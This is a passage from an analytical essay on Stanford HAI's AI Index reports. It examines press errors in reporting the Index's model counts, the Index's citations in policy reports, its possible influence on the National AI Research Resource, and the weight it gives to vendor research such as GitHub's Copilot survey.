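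The press got some of the counts slightly wrong. Lazzaro wrote in a Fortune newsletter in April that American companies released 62 notable models in 2023, while the May 2024 version of the report gives 61. HAI may have revised the number in between, or Fortune may have made a mistake. A difference of one hardly matters when China's count was 15. The more important error was attributing all the models to companies, because the count covers American institutions of all kinds, including universities.

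The Batch made a larger error when it reported 32 foundation models for 2022, while the 2024 edition counts 72. Developers released 44% of those 72 openly, or about 32, so the newsletter probably mistook the number of open models for the total. Lazzaro correctly reported that releases had doubled, although she called them all large language models. She also avoided HAI's misprint of "percentage points" for the rise in incidents, but repeated its misleading statement that the "total number" of American AI regulations had grown by 56.3%.

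### Citations in policy documents

Policy reports cite the AI Index. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites the 2024 edition. So does *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research. These citations show that people advising governments treated the Index as a standard source, but not that any government acted differently because of it.

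The NSF workshop dealt with public computing for universities, a policy on which the Index may have had some effect. The National AI Research Resource is a program to give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power and data. HAI had advocated such a resource. It attributed industry's lead to universities' lack of resources, which is also one of the main arguments for the program.

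The program's federal task force published its implementation plan in January 2023, three months before the 2023 edition, so neither edition could have shaped the plan. Of the two, only the 2023 edition could have helped bring about the pilot version, which NSF opened in January 2024, three months before the 2024 edition. Earlier editions may have mattered more. Showing that the count of 32 models against three changed a decision would require something like an official's account of what persuaded the agency. Even testimony that quoted the figure would be ambiguous, because advocates often look for numbers to support a position they already hold.

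HAI's advocacy gives it an interest in the finding that universities have fallen behind, but this is little reason to doubt the finding, which holds in every version of Epoch AI's list. The count of models alone does not justify public computing, though. Given Cottier and colleagues' estimate of what GPT-4's hardware cost to acquire, it would be hard to support a model on that scale with a resource shared among many universities. Such a resource would probably be more useful for smaller models and for research on existing ones.

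### Criticism of the Index

Published criticism of the AI Index as an institution seems scarce compared with coverage of its findings. Stanford HAI says it wants the report to be the world's "most credible and authoritative" source of data on AI, and reporters have largely accepted it as such. Lazzaro called the 2024 edition "unquestionably the deepest and most thorough overview" then available.

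The reports' ties to industry are an obvious target for criticism, but ETCentric mentioned only as background that Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face had helped with the 2023 edition. Although the Index's steering committee included people from Google and Anthropic in both years, the 2024 edition criticized both companies by name for inconsistent reporting on responsible AI benchmarks.

The use of companies' research on their own products is a more concrete problem. In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI announced that tools like Copilot, which writes computer code, were "tangibly helping workers". It based this on a survey by GitHub, which sells Copilot, in which 88% of respondents said they felt more productive. HAI named GitHub as the source, but the result does not show that respondents got more done.

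The 2024 edition had better evidence, including measured times, though some of it still came from the company selling the tools. ZDNET relayed a review by Microsoft, GitHub's owner, in which workers using Copilot tools finished tasks in 26% to 73% less time, which would let them do 35% to 270% more tasks an hour. The outside studies in the same article found smaller gains, such as 14.2% more calls handled by call-center agents and 12.2% higher productivity among consultants. The gap is a good reason to give Microsoft's figures less weight, though it does not prove they are inflated, because the studies covered different jobs.
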